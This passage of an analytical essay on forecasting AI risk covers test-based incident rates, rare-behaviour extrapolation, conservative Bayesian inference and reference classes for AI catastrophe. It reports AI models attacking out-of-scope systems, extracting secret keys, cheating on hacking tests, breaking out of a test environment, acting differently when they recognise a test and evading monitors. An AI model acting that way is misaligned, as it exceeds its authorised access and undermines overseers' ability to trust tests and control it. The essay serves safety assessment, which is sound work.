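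From one generation to the next, the frequency rose nearly fivefold for one behaviour and fell to zero for a closely related one. In the beta model, *k* should be small for a class whose members differ this much, so the new system's own record should soon outweigh its predecessor's. But that record has to be for the behaviour we care about. Astra's clean result with decoys, for example, would have predicted the result of AISI's test less well than Sol's 6.3% did.

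The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the model. Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it in early testing. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attempted the full attack in 4 of 49. The rate of attacks in deployment would therefore depend partly on how carefully customers write their instructions, which tests of the model cannot measure.

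Reaching conclusions about systems from other developers is harder still. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking exercises by using a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for Sol. That record supports a forecast that the next advanced model will sometimes cheat too, but it is less useful for predicting how. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's models mostly searched the internet or attacked other systems, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of their test environment.

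### Tests as a sample of deployment

Kyburg would let a forecaster treat test episodes as a sample of deployment episodes as long as she knows of nothing that makes them atypical. Forecasters usually know of several things that make test episodes atypical for current AI systems.

Testers pick tasks that they expect to cause trouble. The instructions for writing AISI's scenarios described the situations most likely to produce the behaviour. This is a good way to find a failure, but the 29.2% is a frequency among scenarios made for that purpose, and no customer's workload is a random sample of them.

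OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by starting from 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Sol and Astra each write a new one, using simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the new turns and flagged 34 of Astra's (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as seriously misaligned. In one flagged case, the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, when the user had only asked about duplicate notifications.

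These tasks are much closer to deployment than a hacking exercise is. But each result covers only one turn, and a task can have many. Other models produced the earlier turns, so the simulation can't show how the conversation would have gone if Astra had handled it from the start. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, which would worry a forecaster of S in particular.

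#### When a model recognises the test

A further difficulty has no close parallel in the testing of, say, smoke detectors. Language models can often tell that they are in a test, and they may act differently when they do. Let *u* be the share of test runs in which the model doesn't recognise the test, and let *f* be the frequency of failure in all the runs. Then

$$f = u\,f_{\text{unrecognised}} + (1-u)\,f_{\text{recognised}}$$

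The frequency in unrecognised runs is probably the better guide to deployment, where models have less reason to suspect a test. But the testers observe only *f*. Suppose that S recognised 480 of its 600 tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 120 tests would then be relevant to deployment, and the 3/*n* bound would rise from 0.5% to 2.5% per test.

The effect can also go the other way. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by pointing out that its targets were simulated. If Astra took 60% of AISI's runs to be simulations (an invented figure), the overall attack frequency of 29.2% could come entirely from those runs, with no attacks in the rest. It could also come entirely from the other 40%, where the frequency would then be 73%.

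Testers can narrow this range by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In OpenAI's simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So test awareness, at least where it appeared in the text, doesn't explain Astra's advantage. In tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, however, half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model either way.

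The method depends on models writing down what affects their behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol. AISI's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks that its surroundings were simulated. The remarks may also be excuses. In one case, Astra called a 64-character string fake because it miscounted the characters as 63.

If an agent is more willing to attack a system it believes is simulated, its behaviour in deployment depends on how often it mistakes real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the models had been told they were in a simulation when they were not.

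#### Safeguards and repairs

AISI switched off the filters to see what the model itself would do. OpenAI's released version has filters, and OpenAI monitors every use of the model with tools. If the filters and monitoring stopped 99 attempts in 100, a rate of 29.2% would fall to about 0.3% on the same scenarios. Nobody has published how often they would stop attempts in AISI's scenarios, and a test without safeguards can't measure it.

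Developers and testers also tighten their controls after an incident. AISI has been adding network controls and live monitoring to its exercises. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after July, when its agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The set-ups have changed since that summer's incident frequencies were recorded, which is a reason to expect fewer incidents from the same models. But some newer models are much better at hacking.

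Repairs can also make later tests less informative. Suppose S's developer adjusts the system whenever it fails a test and then runs all 600 tests again. If the adjustments do nothing and the chance of failure stays at 1 in 1,000 per test, each attempt has a 55% chance of a clean result, and the developer has a 98% chance of getting at least one within five attempts. The forecaster therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed before this one passed. OpenAI built some tests only after Astra had finished training, which partly addresses this problem because nobody could have tuned the model against them.

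### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Even if the tests were a random sample of deployment, there would be far too few of them to reveal rare failures directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by looking at how close the model came to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single try will almost always make the request look harmless. They call the probability that a request produces the harmful answer its elicitation probability, which in this case is about 0.1%.

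They then ask how bad the worst request will be in a larger set. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Theory about extreme values suggests, and their data roughly confirm, that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *c* and α are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

Suppose the worst request in 100 works one time in a million and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. Yet every request in the original test might have been refused when tried once.

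Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Anthropic models. From between 100 and 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than only the worst ones. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

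To get the risk for a whole deployment, they combine the separate probabilities:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every trial has the same chance. When requests arrive at random, the risk depends mainly on the total of their chances. But if a malicious user can find the bad request and send it again, it matters a great deal which request that is.

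The method assumes, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, that test requests and deployment requests come from the same source. It therefore solves the problem of scale but not the problem of atypical tests. It would also be expensive for S. Most of their experiments calculated the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model, which takes one step. Estimating an elicitation probability for S would take many runs of the same task, and an agent's episode can take hours. In one of AISI's later hacking exercises, a typical successful run by Astra cost $429, so 600 runs would cost about a quarter of a million dollars. To reduce the cost, a developer could save an episode at the moment when S finds a password and replay only the next step, but the forecast would then cover only the moments that someone had thought to save.

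### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars also have to show that failures are very rare using a limited number of tests. They have other grounds for confidence, such as the way the software was built, but these seldom justify a full prior distribution over *p*. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the part of her prior that she can defend, then reports the least favourable result among all priors consistent with that part.

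Suppose she can defend 90% confidence that S's chance of an incident is at most 1 in 10,000 per episode. Call the confidence θ and the limit ε. After *n* clean episodes, how confident can she be that the chance is below some looser limit *b*? The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, where clean tests favour it least, and the remaining 10% just above *b*, where clean tests do the least to rule it out. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence is then at least

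$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With 600 clean episodes, she can be 99.4% confident that the chance is below 1 in 200 and 93.9% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. She would need about 2,700 clean episodes to be 99% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. Her confidence in the original limit of 1 in 10,000 stays at 90%, because the worst prior puts the other 10% on chances just above that limit, and no number of clean tests could distinguish those from the limit itself.

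This answers part of Kyburg's complaint about priors, because the assessor no longer has to invent a whole curve and anyone can see which number the result depends on. Kyburg would still ask what frequency supports the 90%.

For a long deployment, the worst-case estimate depends almost entirely on that starting number. Suppose she has 90% confidence that S can't cause an incident at all, because it has no route to an outside system, and can say nothing about how likely an incident is if she is wrong. The worst-case probability of getting through 100,000 episodes safely is 90% before any tests and 90.3% after 600 clean ones. The tests add only 0.3 percentage points, so she should spend her time checking the argument that S has no such route. She couldn't base an argument like this on the model alone, because Jones and colleagues found that many requests that look safe have a small chance of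 producing the harmful answer.

#### Whether a predecessor's record counts

A developer may argue that its new version is at least as safe as the old one, so our beliefs about the old one are a cautious prior for the new. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and their colleagues warn that this reasoning can be too optimistic even when the new version is certainly at least as safe.

Suppose the old version's chance of an incident per episode was equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The new version's chance is still 1 in 10,000 in the first case, but falls to 1 in 500 in the second. The new version then passes 600 tests.

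| Prior for the new version | Probability of the bad case after 600 clean tests | Expected chance per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The old version's: 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 | 0.3% | 1 in 8,000 |
| The correct one: 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500 | 24% | 1 in 1,800 |

Someone who borrowed the old prior would estimate the risk at less than a quarter of its true value. Under that prior, a dangerous system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each test. It would almost never pass all 600, so the clean record seems to rule it out. The improvement cut that chance to 1 in 500, so a dangerous system is now harder to catch and would pass all 600 tests 30% of the time.

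The same could happen with real models. If training removes most of a bad tendency but not all of it, later tests will find less of it, and a forecaster who is thinking of the old model's failures will be too reassured. With Astra, it was unclear whether the model was safer than Sol at all, because it was safer on some tests and more dangerous on AISI's.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to build a quantitative risk model, which divides the path to harm into steps and estimates each one separately. For S, the steps might be trying to get into an outside system, getting past the monitoring, and succeeding in the attack. Suppose S tries in 1 episode in 1,000, the monitoring misses 1% of attempts, and half of the missed attempts succeed. Then

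$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.000005$$

Over 100,000 episodes, this gives a 39% chance of at least one incident. Some of the steps may have good records of their own, as S's network filter does.

However, each number must be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The monitoring might miss 1% of ordinary violations but 20% of those that S tries to hide. If S usually tries to hide its attempts, the yearly risk rises from 39% to over 99.9%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, but stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it had asked the model to do so. Nobody knows how well this result applies to an agent that has its own reasons for hiding something.

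Estimating the success rate from a predecessor is no easier. In December 2026, AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol had failed every time, whereas Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A risk model that multiplied the probabilities of each step, and used Sol's success rate for this one, would have estimated Astra's risk as zero.

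These results overstate the danger in some ways. A configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, and no human defenders were watching. The results also show only what a model can do when told to attack, not how often it would attack unasked. Still, 11 successes in 11 runs would be unlikely if the success rate under the same conditions were below about 76%. If S's developer replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, S may make fewer attempts but cause more incidents, because a larger share of its attempts could succeed.

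### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* also links the decision to behaviour that AISI had observed in GPT-6 Astra, but gives no figures. On these accounts, OpenAI acted on evidence about the system itself. A forecaster who relied on the release of the model's predecessor as a precedent would have expected OpenAI to release the new model too.

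OpenAI could make this decision without a good estimate of the yearly risk, because failures in a test can be much stronger evidence than clean results. Suppose S had caused one incident in its 600 tests. The 95% interval for its chance per test would run from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 110. If the tests were typical of deployment, then even at the low end of that range S would have a 98.5% chance of an incident within 100,000 episodes. That one incident would raise the forecaster's estimate from 15% to near certainty, whereas 600 clean tests barely changed it.

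Hard tests reduce this difference. If each test is 1,000 times as likely to provoke an incident as ordinary use, the bottom of the range corresponds to a yearly risk of only 0.4%, although the top still makes an incident more likely than not. A developer can therefore be right to dismiss a failure as the product of an extreme test. But this argument relies on the same factor that the analyst needed to take comfort from a clean record, and the developer has to use the same value for clean results and failures.

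## Base rates in forecasts of AI catastrophe

The forecaster of S can use the record of 40 earlier agents, six of which had incidents. There is no comparable record for estimating the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Nothing has ever caused human extinction, so its frequency is zero in every class of past events. Forecasters disagree about whether any of those classes provides much evidence about AI.

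In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting past cases, calculating from a theory they both trust, or pointing to a good record of personal judgment. They accept that no reference class is uniquely correct. Car insurers might get answers 20% apart from different sets of past drivers, but that is close enough to set a premium. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things we don't know.

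We can sometimes estimate the probability of an outcome that has never occurred. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but we have records of thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help us estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate of asteroid risk because it concerns a purely physical system. An AI seizing control of a country might differ in more than scale from an agent logging in to the wrong server, so extrapolating from today's incidents could give a poor estimate of its probability.

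Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies Hájek's argument to "P(doom)", the common name for the probability a person assigns to AI catastrophe. It compares P(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from parish records, that about 36 in 100 London children died before the age of six. It points out that the next year's records could have proved Graunt wrong, while no observation could refute a P(doom) of 30%. No single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either, but we trust rain forecasts because we can check hundreds of them together. We can't do that for forecasts of human extinction.

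### Acting without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that limits the release of AI models needs a probability it can explain. They don't object to these forecasts as research. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk.

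Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that this advice already contains estimates, because it assumes that restrictions would increase the risk by some amount and that the right policies suit some range of estimates. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from.

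Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a quarter of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when

$$p \times 0.25 \times \$100\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

which means when *p* is above 0.04%. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if nobody wrote a number down.

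This holds only for a government that decides by expected cost. Another government might reject the rule to protect liberty, whatever the probability. And rejecting the rule implies only an upper limit on *p*, which is much less informative than an estimate. Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability for the next one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap, reversible steps, and set thresholds for observable harms. This approach is sensible where cheap steps are enough, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a rule that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.04%.

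A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if the forecasts are unreliable, we can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and we should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

An example of Hickman's shows the value of explicit numbers, though not in the way she intended. She imagines someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because the possibility of the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.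 Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead.

### A survey of candidate classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff uses reference classes to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans will cause human extinction by 2070. He calls the work rough, and his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes.

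One reference class consists of past inventions that might have seemed threatening, none of which caused extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a beta prior with *m* = 50% and *k* = 1, so after *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next is 0.5/(*n* + 1). His lowest and highest results, 0.61% and 6.33%, correspond to about 81 separate inventions and about seven categories of invention. Grouping the same inventions into categories makes the estimated risk about ten times as high.

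No earlier technology has wiped us out, and people sometimes argue from this that AI won't either. By the 3/*n* rule, 81 harmless inventions are compatible with a risk of nearly 4% each, so the record counts against an estimate of 20% but gives little reason to reduce an estimate of 1% to zero. The record may be even weaker evidence than this, because any living observer will find one without a human extinction, however large the past risks were. Freitas-Groff thinks this effect matters more for natural risks over long periods than for recent man-made ones.

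He gives the most weight to species that were much more capable than those before them, and asks what share of other species' resources they took. For the first fifty years of superhuman AGI, the weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 425 times lower. These are some of the figures behind them:

| Measure of human dominance | Share | Share divided by 450 |
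|---|---|---|
| Decline in wildlife populations since 1970 | 69% | 0.15% |
| Land used by humans | 50% | 0.11% |
| Earth's surface used by humans | 15% | 0.03% |
| Animal biomass that is human or domesticated | 4% | 0.009% |
| All biomass that is human or domesticated | 0.016% | 0.00004% |

There are about 450 species of primate, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, only humans have taken a sizable share of anything. If the reference class is primate species, the average species' share is the human share divided by 450. He also tries other classes, dividing each figure by the number of great ape species (8), great ape genera (4) or primate genera (72). He gives half the weight to the possibility that AI would spread no faster than a biological species and so take almost nothing in fifty years, which halves both means.

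The means differ so much because the geometric mean is more sensitive to very small numbers. The arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.11% is about 25%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 2.3%. If the 0.11% were a thousand times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to less than 0.1%.

The appropriate mean depends on what the entries represent. If one of them is the right share for AI and the weights are our credences in each, the expected share is the arithmetic mean, just as Lewis averaged the possible chances of a coin. A geometric mean makes more sense for several rough measurements of one quantity, where some are too high by a large factor and others too low. The human share and the same share divided by 450 come from different reference classes, so they aren't two measurements of one quantity. This makes the arithmetic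 mean easier to defend here, but most of its value comes from the undivided figures, which all describe a single species.

The geometric mean is also much more sensitive to the weights and entries used. With equal weights, the entries that Freitas-Groff lists would give an arithmetic mean of about 7%, close to his 5.99%, but a geometric mean of about 0.5%, roughly 35 times the one he reports. His choice of weights may explain part of this gap. His reported minimum is also about 2,000 times smaller than any value the listed entries produce, so his spreadsheet must contain either a figure missing from the list or a mistake.

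Both means estimate how much AI would control, not the probability of catastrophe. Freitas-Groff notes that AI control could in theory benefit people. The same class gives 6.69% and 0.524% for the share of other species that die out.

### Which outside view?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". Kahneman and Lovallo used it to mean a forecast from a reference class. Kokotajlo has heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting claims that sound weird, and correcting for a suspected bias by intuition. He worries that people trust these other methods because of studies that tested only reference classes. If people had to say "reference class" instead, others would ask which class they meant and why it was the best one.

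Ben Garfinkel, another AI researcher, replied that most of these methods do have something in common, because they use statistics about similar cases rather than a causal model of the case at hand. He thinks people reason so badly about complex social questions that even a rough reference class often helps. In his example, people argued that AI had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached an insect's computing power, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But Hans Moravec had said in 1988 that AI had recently reached insect level, and Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that it had done so in the 1970s. Earlier experts had formed the same impression from much weaker systems, which is a good reason to distrust it. Garfinkel's reference class measures how reliable a kind of judgment is, much as the analyst's past verdicts did for S. It can weaken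 an argument for an early catastrophe without supplying the probability of one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, suggests a test for whether a group of cases counts as a reference class. If the new case differs from the members more than they differ from one another, he calls the comparison an analogy. Freitas-Groff's species class probably fails this test. A superhuman AI would have no biological body or ancestors, and the species it might displace would have designed it. Humans and the other apes differ from one another much less than that. The 40 earlier agents may pass the test for S, unless its new training method is a bigger change than any difference among them.

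David Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), argues in *Multitudinous outside views* that we can't choose a reference class without some model of the world. To estimate Kim Jong Un's life expectancy, a demographer might start with North Korean men aged 37, and a political scientist with dictators of small countries. For AI, Manheim suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would choose heavily promoted technologies that haven't yet attracted much investment, while Yudkowsky would choose the evolution of intelligence.

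He advises consulting many models, but thinks working out what each one implies is better than averaging them. He recalls a forecasting tournament in which others modelled share prices from historical data. He scored far better by using the probabilities implied by option prices (options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). This is one person's memory, and it concerns questions on which traders had already staked money.

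For AI catastrophe, the choice between reference classes often depends on a disputed premise. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, AI will start improving itself in a loop that makes it far more capable. Forecasters who accept this have little use for the class of earlier technologies, because none of them redesigned itself, while those who reject it can reasonably treat AI as one more technology. Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research might resolve the disagreement, but counting more inventions won't.

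In a good reference class, we should also count the outcome we are asking about, and we should be able to list the members without knowing how they turned out. Freitas-Groff's class of product defects fails the first condition because it includes the share of meat that producers recall. His class of inventions may fail the second because our view of which old inventions once looked threatening could depend on what they later did.

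Even when we can't get a probability from a reference class, it may help us test an argument. Many arguments for AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek survival and resources. Freitas-Groff points out that this should apply to intelligent animals too. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. This is some evidence that greater intelligence doesn't bring control by itself.

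### What forecasters' records show

Most of the evidence on starting from base rates comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. In his Good Judgment Project, which competed in US government-funded tournaments, volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events and the organisers later scored their forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ordinary people did as well as experts in some domains, and perhaps better. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

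That describes how good forecasters work, but it doesn't show how much the base rate helped them, because they also combined many sources of information and trained themselves to avoid common biases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that their record is limited to short time horizons. Garfinkel still draws some encouragement from the tournaments. Every political event fits many reference classes, and good forecasters seem to have chosen among them well enough. However, they could learn from their mistakes within months.

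In 2022, the institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 superforecasters and experts. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts. The median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers also rewarded them for persuading others.

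Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use past scores to decide which forecasters to believe. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows it too but never reports less than 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule. With squared error, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that we can't detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks.

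This conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be needed under either rule. Looking only at unlikely events is easier still. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true chances are one in a million. If the forecasts were right, we would expect three of the events to happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. With the true chances, almost certainly none will. We can therefore detect a habit of overestimating very small chances on ordinary questions, but we can't check whether it carries over to human extinction.

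Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push people toward the high end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that happens. But the logarithmic rule rewards people for reporting the average of the chances they consider possible, weighted by their credence in each. Someone with 90% credence in a risk of one in a million and 10% credence in a risk of 10% should report about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here one in a million, might be closer to what she believes. On Lewis's account, however, her credence is 1%, and she should use that figure in the calculation about the safety rule.

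### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. But both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the scores that language models later achieved.

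| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that many of the others suspected recent advances were the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Anyone who used those disappointments as a reference class was misled, but the scores don't show how each person reached a forecast, and the experts also gave these results less than even odds. Someone who extrapolated from the most recent years of progress would also have been using past cases, and might have done better. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against that one reference class than against using reference classes at all.

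The benchmark results are also a reason to trust the experts more on the pace of AI. On MMLU, the experts had given the actual result about 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the ratios for all three benchmarks gives about 17, which would be strong evidence if the benchmarks were independent. But the same advances in language models probably raised all three scores, so the combined ratio may not be much above 3.

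A forecast of extinction also depends on what a powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, so disagreement about whether such AI will arrive this century explains little of the gap.

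The participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might narrow the gap between the two groups. Karger put the initial gap at about 25 percentage points, and the participants estimated that the best question would close it by only about one point. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding. A forecaster's record on short-range questions can discredit a low estimate of catastrophe that relies on slow progress, but it has much less bearing on one that relies on people keeping control.

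### From AI as a whole to one system

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much more to AI as a whole than to S. An incident in S's first year is an ordinary kind of event, with 40 predecessors and an outcome known within twelve months. Someone who forecasts incidents for dozens of such agents will build a record that others can score. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones for similar reasons. A good record still wouldn't determine the probability for S alone.

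A probability of catastrophe for AI as a whole tells us little about S. If AI had a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and 1,000 systems shared that risk equally, each would have a chance of about 0.003%. But the risk probably isn't spread equally, and most of it may come from a few systems far more capable than the rest. To decide whether S is one of them, we need evidence about S, such as whether it can copy itself or evade deactivation. Freitas-Groff's classes describe the arrival of a new kind of agent or invention, so they matter for S only insofar as S might be the first of its kind. A forecaster can include them with the same sort of mixture she used when she doubted that S belonged with the earlier agents.

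The tournament's errors about AI progress matter more directly for S. If AI improves faster than forecasters expect, the records of S's predecessors will go out of date faster, and the 40 agents in her table may have been much less capable than S. This gives her a reason to widen her estimate but not to move it up or down, because a more capable system can be safer in some situations and more dangerous in others, as GPT-6 Astra was compared with Sol.
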